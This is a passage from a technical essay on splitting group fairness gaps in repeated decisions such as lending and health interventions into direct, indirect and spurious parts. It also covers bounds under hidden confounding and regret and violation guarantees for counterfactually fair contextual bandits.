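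The notifications lowered average mood slightly, and delayed effects make up about 93 per cent of the total effect. The decline is consistent with the results of NeCamp and colleagues, who found that notifications helped interns whose mood had been low the week before and harmed those whose mood had been high. Most of the recorded moods were above 6, in the range where Ge and colleagues expected harm. The mood-dependent policy appears to raise average mood by about as much as the notifications lowered it, but this estimate may be too favourable because the policy was learned from the same trial.

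The contrast between the immediate and delayed effects is less striking than it looks, because the delayed effect is an accumulation of small immediate effects. The state in this model is the previous mood score, so a notification can affect later moods only by first changing the current one. If a fixed share of each day's mood carried over to the next, that share would have to be about 0.93 to turn an immediate effect of −0.007 into a delayed effect of −0.093. The immediate effect is too uncertain for the 0.93 figure to mean much, but the calculation shows how strongly the result depends on the persistence of mood.

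Whether 0.75 is the right probability also depends on what "treated" means. In the design that NeCamp and colleagues describe, 0.75 matches the chance of being assigned a *week* of notifications. Within such a week, the app sent a notification each day with probability 0.5, so the overall daily chance was 0.375. If "treated" means being in a notification week, 0.75 is right, but the treatment then stays the same for seven days at a time. Yesterday's notifications could then affect today's mood in ways that yesterday's score does not capture, and those effects would be counted as effects of today's treatment. Luo and colleagues avoided this by analysing weekly averages for 1,196 of the interns, so that each time point matched one random assignment. They also treated heart rate and its variability as mediators.

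### From one population to a gap between groups

The intern analysis does not compare groups, so it has no counterpart to SPE.

A bank would estimate the gain gap and its parts by applying the estimators to each group separately and subtracting the results. Each group needs its own transition probabilities, state visits and coverage. Coverage can fail for only one group, for example if the policy approves every high-level applicant from $s^+$ but only some from $s^-$. The sampling errors of the two groups also combine, so a small disadvantaged group can make the split imprecise even if the bank has data on a million people in the other group.

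Ge and colleagues' outcome is a mood score, which can stay high or low indefinitely. Qualification gain measures *changes* in standing. A person's additive gains sum to their final standing minus their initial standing, which cannot exceed the length of the scale, so their average gain per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The long-run average gain is therefore zero under both the learned and reference policies, which makes *C* and SPE zero. The hybrid average need not be zero, so DPE and IPE can be large and cancel each other out.

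In the two-state example, everyone in A eventually reaches High under the learned policy and stays there, while members of B spend two thirds of their time there. The long-run direct part per round is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, and the delayed parts are −0.1 and −0.3. DPE is therefore −0.2 and IPE is 0.2. Because these cancel, an analyst who looked only at the total would conclude that there was no gap, even though members of B spend less time in High.

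One solution is to keep the number of rounds fixed, as Lear and Zhang do. The bank must then estimate the ratio of state visits separately for each round, because everyone starts in Low and the share of people in each state is still changing from round to round.

Another solution is to use people's standing after each round as the outcome. This leaves the direct part unchanged, because the learned policy and the hybrid start each round from the same state. The delayed part now includes the lasting improvement in standing. Without loans, A would spend half its time in High and B one sixth, and lending adds one half to each share. The direct and delayed parts are 0.1 and 0.4 for A, and 0.3 and 0.2 for B. The long-run gap in standing is one third, and SPE accounts for all of it because the DPE of −0.2 and the IPE of 0.2 cancel. The bank could estimate these averages with Ge and colleagues' method,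 but they measure something different from the gap of 0.17 after two rounds.

### Unequal starting points

Lear and Zhang's version of *C* that counts the groups' initial lead adds another quantity to estimate, the starting term $G_s$. If $X$ is a person's actual starting state and $X_s$ the one they would have had in group *s*, Lear and Zhang define this term as

$$G_s = \sum_{x, x'} g^s(x, x')\,P(X_s = x', X = x).$$

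The formula pairs each person's actual state with their counterfactual one, and no experiment can show both. Lear and Zhang estimate the counterfactual state with a method by Pawlowski and others (2020), which fits a neural causal model to the data. For each sampled person, the method infers the background factors that would explain their actual state. It then changes the person's group, keeps those factors fixed, and calculates the new state. Lear and Zhang average the changes over the population and add the difference $G_{s^+} - G_{s^-}$ to the gain gap.

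The pairing requires strong assumptions, because models that fit the same data can match people differently. Suppose half of $s^-$ starts at level 4 and half at level 6, while half of $s^+$ starts at level 6 and half at level 8. Two models could fit these data equally well. In one, joining $s^+$ would move people from 4 to 6 and from 6 to 8. In the other, it would move people from 4 to 8 and leave those at 6 where they are.

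This does not matter for the group average, because $G_s$ depends only on average scores. Both models give an average rise of two levels, so the bank can skip the neural model. The bank would need the individual counterfactuals to say how much a particular applicant's group had lowered their score, or how unequal that effect was within the group.

Taken literally, the description of the calculation is also inconsistent with the experiments. Lear and Zhang say they average $X_s - X$, the change in level, but their experiments score gains by rescaled cubes. A move from level 5 to level 7 is a change of 2 in levels but only about 0.8 on their scale from 1 to 10. Adding the change in level to gains measured on the rescaled scale would exaggerate that head start.

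### Fair access to counselling

Wang and colleagues need individual counterfactuals for a different purpose, since their policies use them to make decisions. They call a policy counterfactually fair if each person would have the same chance of every decision had they belonged to another group, with the same past decisions and background factors. Leaving group membership out of the policy's inputs is not enough, because other inputs may carry information about it. For example, they cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, which could lead an algorithm to give them less help.

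The method estimates what each person's state would have been in every group and gives the policy all of these states. Suppose a patient reports a pain score of 5 when the model predicted 4 for someone in their group with the same previous state and treatment. The method assumes that background factors simply add to the predicted score, so this patient would also score 1 above the prediction in the other group. If the model predicts 5.5 for the corresponding person in that group, the counterfactual score is 6.5. The next week's calculation starts from 5 in one group and 6.5 in the other, so the method has to proceed week by week.

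Wang and colleagues tested the method on data from PowerED, a trial that aimed to reduce opioid misuse. Each week for 12 weeks, an algorithm assigned each of 207 patients to a brief automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. The researchers measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if a patient's group changed. A policy that used all the information, including the patient's group, tended to favour younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients.

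Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same patients' data under a weaker assumption in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They match people by rank, so someone at the 70th percentile of what the model predicts for their own group is matched to the 70th percentile for the other group.

| Share of decisions that would change | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
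|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measured by Wang and colleagues* | | | | |
| Policy uses the group | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Policy leaves the group out | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| *Measured by Zhang and colleagues* | | | | |
| Policy uses the group | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Policy leaves the group out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
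| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In both analyses, using the group directly makes decisions much less fair, but the finer comparisons differ. For ethnicity, Wang and colleagues' method does better than leaving the group out in their own analysis but not in the later one. Each team had to estimate the counterfactuals with a model. Zhang and colleagues used their own matching procedure, which may favour their method, and they acknowledge that the accuracy of their measure depends on this step.

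The fair policy lost little value in either analysis. In the first, with education as the sensitive attribute, its estimated value was 57.05, compared with 57.09 for the policy that used all the information. But choosing calls at random scored 56.61, so the trial could hardly have revealed a large loss.

These results show who gets which call, but they do not show how much of any long-run difference in opioid misuse came from the calls, from the states that earlier calls led to, or from circumstances outside the trial. Nobody appears to have published a field estimate of DPE, IPE and SPE for two groups, although one may exist under other names in medicine or economics.

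PowerED would be difficult to start with because every option in the algorithm's arm was a call of some kind. The data therefore contain no untreated weeks, and the reference would have to be something like a brief automated call every week. The intern trial is better suited, since it has many weeks without notifications and its random assignment did not depend on group, but its estimates of the gap would be imprecise. If the interns formed two equal groups and the estimates were as variable in each as in the whole trial, the difference between the groups' total effects would have a standard error of about 0.08. The trial could then reliably detect a difference in how notifications affected the groups' moods only if it were at least about 0.16, while the estimated average effect across all interns was only 0.10.

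## When the parts cannot be learned from the data

A larger trial would fix imprecise estimates, but some failures remain however much data a bank collects. One occurs when a hidden factor affects both the decision and what happens next. Another occurs when the people or decisions needed to estimate the parts never appear in the data.

### Ranges instead of values

Suppose loan officers can override the policy, and some of them notice whether an applicant's job is secure, which is not in the records. Consider only the first round of the two-state example, when everyone is in Low and half of each group gets a loan. Half of A's borrowers move up to High, as do three tenths of B's borrowers and a tenth of the people refused in each group. The gain is therefore 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, a gap of 0.10. An indirect effect needs more than one round, so DPE and SPE must add up to 0.10.

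To separate them, the bank must know how many of its borrowers would have climbed without a loan. If the officers favoured people with secure jobs, that share could be well above the tenth the bank observes among refused people. The records are consistent with any share from none to all. Each group's untreated gain could therefore be anything from 0.05 to 0.55, SPE anything from −0.50 to 0.50, and DPE anything from −0.40 to 0.60.

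Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) traces the approach to work by Charles Manski around 1990, and describes later models by Rosenbaum and Tan that narrow the range by limiting how strongly a hidden factor can influence decisions. In Tan's model, the odds of approval for someone with a given hidden factor can differ from the average odds in the same state and group by at most a factor of Γ. If the bank approves half of its applicants, Γ = 2 allows an applicant's chance of approval to be between one third and two thirds. In the example, the share of borrowers who would have climbed anyway is then between half and twice the share among refused people.

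| Γ | Untreated gain, each group | SPE | DPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.083 to 0.125 | −0.04 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.075 to 0.15 | −0.075 to 0.075 | 0.025 to 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.067 to 0.20 | −0.13 to 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.05 to 0.55 | −0.50 to 0.50 | −0.40 to 0.60 |

The range for DPE first includes zero when Γ is about 2.4. If a bank can argue from other knowledge that no hidden factor is that strong, it can still conclude that its loans widened the gap. The width of the range also matters for choosing a policy. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) points out that ignoring hidden factors can lead to a harmful policy, while needlessly wide bounds lead to an overcautious one.

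### Bounds on the effects of group membership

Researchers have applied these ideas to fairness mainly by bounding the effects of belonging to a group. In this work, the hidden factors that cause trouble are those associated with group membership, such as birthplace or family background. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives a lending example in which immigrant status is the protected attribute. Race may affect both immigrant status and credit history, but many countries forbid banks to record race.

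Their method rewrites the direct, indirect and spurious effects so that each unknown piece involves only one intervention. It then bounds each piece with a limit like Γ and combines the results. The method assumes a standard causal diagram but does not restrict the number or form of the hidden factors. Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst case of each effect small. On synthetic data with a hidden factor linking group and outcome, the average bounds over five training runs were:

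| Model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came from requiring fairness at all. Allowing for hidden factors improved the direct effect by about a further 0.05, roughly as much as the second model's result varied between runs. The bounds contained the true effects only when the assumed limit was high enough. Schröder and colleagues also predicted sentences for drug offenders from a survey of American prisoners. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, and the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so they cannot be used to check the bounds.

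According to Schröder and colleagues, an analyst who doesn't know the right limit can either argue that the hidden factor is no stronger than some recorded variable, or raise the limit until the range includes zero. The figure of 2.4 above comes from the second approach.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* sets no limit on the strength of hidden factors. Its method generates many complete causal models that fit the data and calculates the effect in each. If the recorded variables have only a few values, this is feasible because a hidden variable with a limited number of values can reproduce both the data and the effect. For four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden factors, 17 values are enough. The analyst needs a causal diagram, which an algorithm can partly infer from the data. The researchers discarded 2,000 early samples, kept the next 4,000 and reported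 the middle 95 per cent of the calculated effects.

The method was applied to COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. The outcome was a score above 5. The table gives, in percentage points, each effect's contribution to the gap.

| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
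| African-American minus others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men minus women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The narrow range for race is less informative than it looks. The inferred diagram has no causal path from race to the score, not even through earlier convictions, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The spurious effect must then equal the whole gap, and the width of four points reflects only the uncertainty in estimating that gap. The result for age is a better guide to what the method can do when all three effects are possible. The direct and spurious ranges there are 42 and 58 points wide, for a gap of 20 points. (The paper also gives a width of 42 points for the spurious effect of age.)

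Each range leaves out 5 per cent of the models that fit the data, so the ranges are not worst-case bounds either. Which models are left out depends partly on the method's starting assumptions about how common each kind of model is, and more data would not remove that dependence.

### Hidden factors in every round

Hidden factors create more uncertainty when decisions repeat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes bounds on a policy's value when a hidden factor can affect every decision. The bounds widen exponentially with the number of rounds because the possible errors multiply. For example, if each round's multiplier could be wrong by up to 1.5 times, the weight an analyst gives to someone refused ten times in a row could be wrong by up to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 times. In the applications the survey reports, the bounds became uninformative at a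 Γ of about 1.5. When a hidden factor could affect only one decision, conclusions about sepsis treatment and about a trial with autistic children held up at Γ values above 5.

Hidden factors affect the parts of the gain gap unequally. Suppose the learned policy includes the officers' overrides, so the records show where people go under it. The hybrid value extends only one round ahead at a time, so hidden factors enter each round's term once, and the range for DPE widens roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The reference value depends on an unbroken series of refusals, so the ranges for SPE and IPE can widen exponentially until they reach the limits of the scale. Over many rounds, a bank with moderately strong hidden factors might get a useful range for DPE but learn almost nothing about IPE.

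*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Shi, Zhou and Gu showing that valid ranges for a policy's value can be obtained if the data contain suitable proxies for the hidden factor. For example, an applicant's occupation might serve as a proxy for job security.

### Learning while deciding

A bank that is still choosing its policy can collect new data as it lends. In the simplest model of this, a *contextual bandit*, applicants arrive one at a time. The bank sees each applicant's features, picks an action, and then sees the reward of that action only. Each applicant is a new person, unaffected by earlier decisions.

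*Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, 2025) adds a fairness requirement to this problem. Let $r_t(a)$ be the expected reward from action $a$ for applicant $t$, and let $r'_t(a)$ be the expected reward if that applicant had belonged to the other group. An action is fair if the two differ by at most a tolerance $\tau$. The bank never observes $r'_t(a)$. It assumes that one formula with unknown coefficients gives both rewards, so it can learn the coefficients from actual applicants and then estimate $r'_t(a)$ from the features the applicant would have had in the other group.

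Two totals measure how well the bank does over *T* applicants. *Regret* is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best fair action $a_t^*$, and *violation* is the amount by which its choices exceed the tolerance:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(a_t)\bigr), \qquad \text{violation} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\bigl(0,\; |r_t(a_t) - r'_t(a_t)| - \tau\bigr).$$

With a good algorithm, both totals grow more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per applicant shrinks towards zero. Regret can be negative, because an unfair action may earn more than the best fair one.

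Huang, Zhang and Wu's earlier *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) aimed to make every decision fair with high probability, but had to assume that a safe policy existed. Chen and colleagues allow unfair decisions while the bank is learning. Their algorithm penalizes estimated unfairness, raising the penalty after unfair choices and lowering it after fair ones. They assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy keep unfairness strictly below the tolerance, and derive bounds on regret and violation that grow roughly with the square root of *T*.

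Their analysis uses a weaker measure of violation than the one above, because very fair rounds can offset unfair ones. With a tolerance of 0.1, one applicant with a difference of 0.3 and two with a difference of zero would give a net violation of zero, even though the fair treatment of the other two does not benefit the first.

*A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) replaces the single requirement with separate limits on the direct, indirect and spurious effects of group membership. The conference also lists it as *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making*. With separate limits, a policy can't pass by using an indirect effect to cancel a large direct one. The new bounds still grow more slowly than *T*. They also don't need Slater's condition, which is useful because guarantees that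 rely on it usually weaken as the spare room shrinks. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) reports that earlier methods without the condition had bounds of order $T^{3/4}$ when applicants could arrive in any order.

### Two worlds with the same records

Huh, Bae and Lee (October 2026) showed in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* that no algorithm can succeed in all such problems without some form of coverage. In a lending version of their example, a bank has two loan products, and all its applicants are alike and come from one group. Product 1 succeeds with probability 3/4 and product 2 with probability 1/2. The tolerance is 1/8.

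In the first world, both products would work equally well for the other group. In the second, product 1 would succeed with probability only 1/8 for that group, so its difference of 5/8 exceeds the tolerance by 1/2. Product 1 is the best fair choice in the first world and product 2 in the second. But the applicants who actually arrive have the same success rates in both worlds, so the bank cannot tell from its records which world it is in.

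| Loss per applicant | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First world | 0 | Regret 1/4 |
| Second world | Regret −1/4, violation 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the bank's policy gives product 1 to an average of $m$ out of $T$ applicants. Because the records look the same in both worlds, $m$ is the same in both. The expected sum of regret and violation is $(T-m)/4$ in the first world and $m/4$ in the second. These add up to $T/4$, so at least one of them is $T/8$ or more. With 1,000 applicants, the expected sum is at least 125 in one of the worlds. However large $T$ is, the average per applicant is at least 1/8 in one of the worlds.

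The example also contradicts the square-root guarantee that Chen and colleagues gave in 2025. It meets their stated conditions, including Slater's, because product 2 is perfectly fair. The guarantee fails even if fair rounds can offset unfair ones, since either the regret in the first world or the net violation in the second is still at least *T*/7. The 2025 proof assumes that predictions improve as quickly for counterfactual applicants as for actual ones, on the ground that both have features from the same set. This assumption fails in the example, where the bank learns nothing about the other group from the applicants it sees.

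Huh and colleagues therefore add a coverage condition. It requires that, if the bank chose actions at random, the features it saw would vary enough to determine every unknown coefficient. They say the 2026 paper by Chen, Tian and Quinn had already added a stronger condition, which requires this variation in the data for each action separately. Huh and colleagues require it only in the data from all actions combined.

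This failure is worse than the missing refusals in the two-state example. The bank could supply those by experiment, but here it could not learn from either product which world it is in.

### The price of finding out

Coverage makes learning possible, but it can still be expensive. Huh and colleagues show this with three actions: a high-reward action H, a safe action S and an informative action E. Everyone knows that S and E are fair. H earns slightly more than S but may be unfair, and only E provides evidence about that. For one choice of the constants in their construction, the figures are:

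| Action | Chance of success | Loss per use if H is fair | Loss per use if H is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.500 | 0 | 0.010 |
| S | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0 |
| E | about 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The success rates of H and S are the same whether or not H is fair. If H is fair, E succeeds with probability 0.269 for everyone. If H is unfair, E succeeds with probability 0.283 for half of the applicants and 0.255 for the other half. Detecting a difference this small takes a few thousand uses of E, and 4,000 uses would cost about 900. A bank with 10,000 applicants would do better to choose S every time, which costs at most 27.

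With more applicants, it becomes worthwhile to find out which possibility is true, but the problem then has a harder version in which the two possibilities differ less. Let $\alpha$ measure how far they differ. Leaving out constants, a bank that does not find out loses about $\alpha T$, and finding out takes about $1/\alpha^2$ uses of E. These two quantities are equal when $\alpha = T^{-1/3}$, and each is then $T^{2/3}$. For a million applicants, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the loss is of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 at a square-root rate. To cut the average loss per applicant tenfold, the bank needs a thousand times as many applicants, compared with a hundred times as many at a square-root rate.

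This is a worst case chosen separately for each *T*, so it does not describe how losses grow in any one problem. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, a bank with enough applicants finds out whether H is fair and can then avoid most further losses.

Huh and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It chooses at random for $m$ rounds and estimates the coefficients. It then rules out the actions that the data show to be unfair and picks the remaining one with the highest plausible reward. With high probability, regret and violation are each at most

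$$m + 1024\,T\sqrt{\frac{V_\star\,\ell}{m}}.$$

Here $V_\star$ measures how imprecisely rewards and fairness can be estimated from random choices, and $\ell$ is a logarithmic term. A second version does not require $V_\star$ in advance, because it goes back to choosing at random whenever its estimates are too uncertain.

The constant makes the guarantee weak in practice. Even if $V_\star$ and $\ell$ were both 1, the best choice of $m$ would give a bound of $192\,T^{2/3}$, which is below *T* only after about seven million applicants. Huh and colleagues' experiments used much less exploration than the theory prescribes. Over 10,000 rounds, their algorithms had lower violations than versions of both algorithms by Chen, Tian and Quinn. They also had lower regret when unfair actions earned nothing. In one set of tests, Huh and colleagues made one feature harder to learn about without changing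 any reward or the fairness of any action. Violations under the first version increased as $V_\star$ rose from 2.6 to 21.5, which supports the theory's account of what makes a problem hard.

### From bandits to long-run decisions

A bandit has no state transitions, so these results do not apply directly to IPE. The meaning of *T* also differs. It is the number of applicants in bandit theory, but the number of rounds in one person's life in the split of the gain gap.

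The impossibility result also holds for repeated lending under the same fairness requirement. One-round lending is a special case of repeated lending, so an algorithm that worked for every long-run problem would have to work for the two loan products too. The guarantees for particular algorithms do not carry over, because an experiment on a borrower can affect that person's later rounds. For instance, if the bank refuses a member of B in High, that person is more likely to start the next round in Low.

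The fairness requirement is different too, because it limits an effect of group membership. For DPE the parallel is still close, because a refusal in High resembles action E in being costly and the only decision that reveals the untreated gain there. For IPE, the bank would also have to learn what a series of refusals leads to. Nobody appears to have published a regret guarantee for a limit on either part.

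The gain gap is easier to control than its parts. A bank can try different policies to find one with a smaller gap, even when it cannot learn from its data how much of the gap is direct, indirect or spurious.
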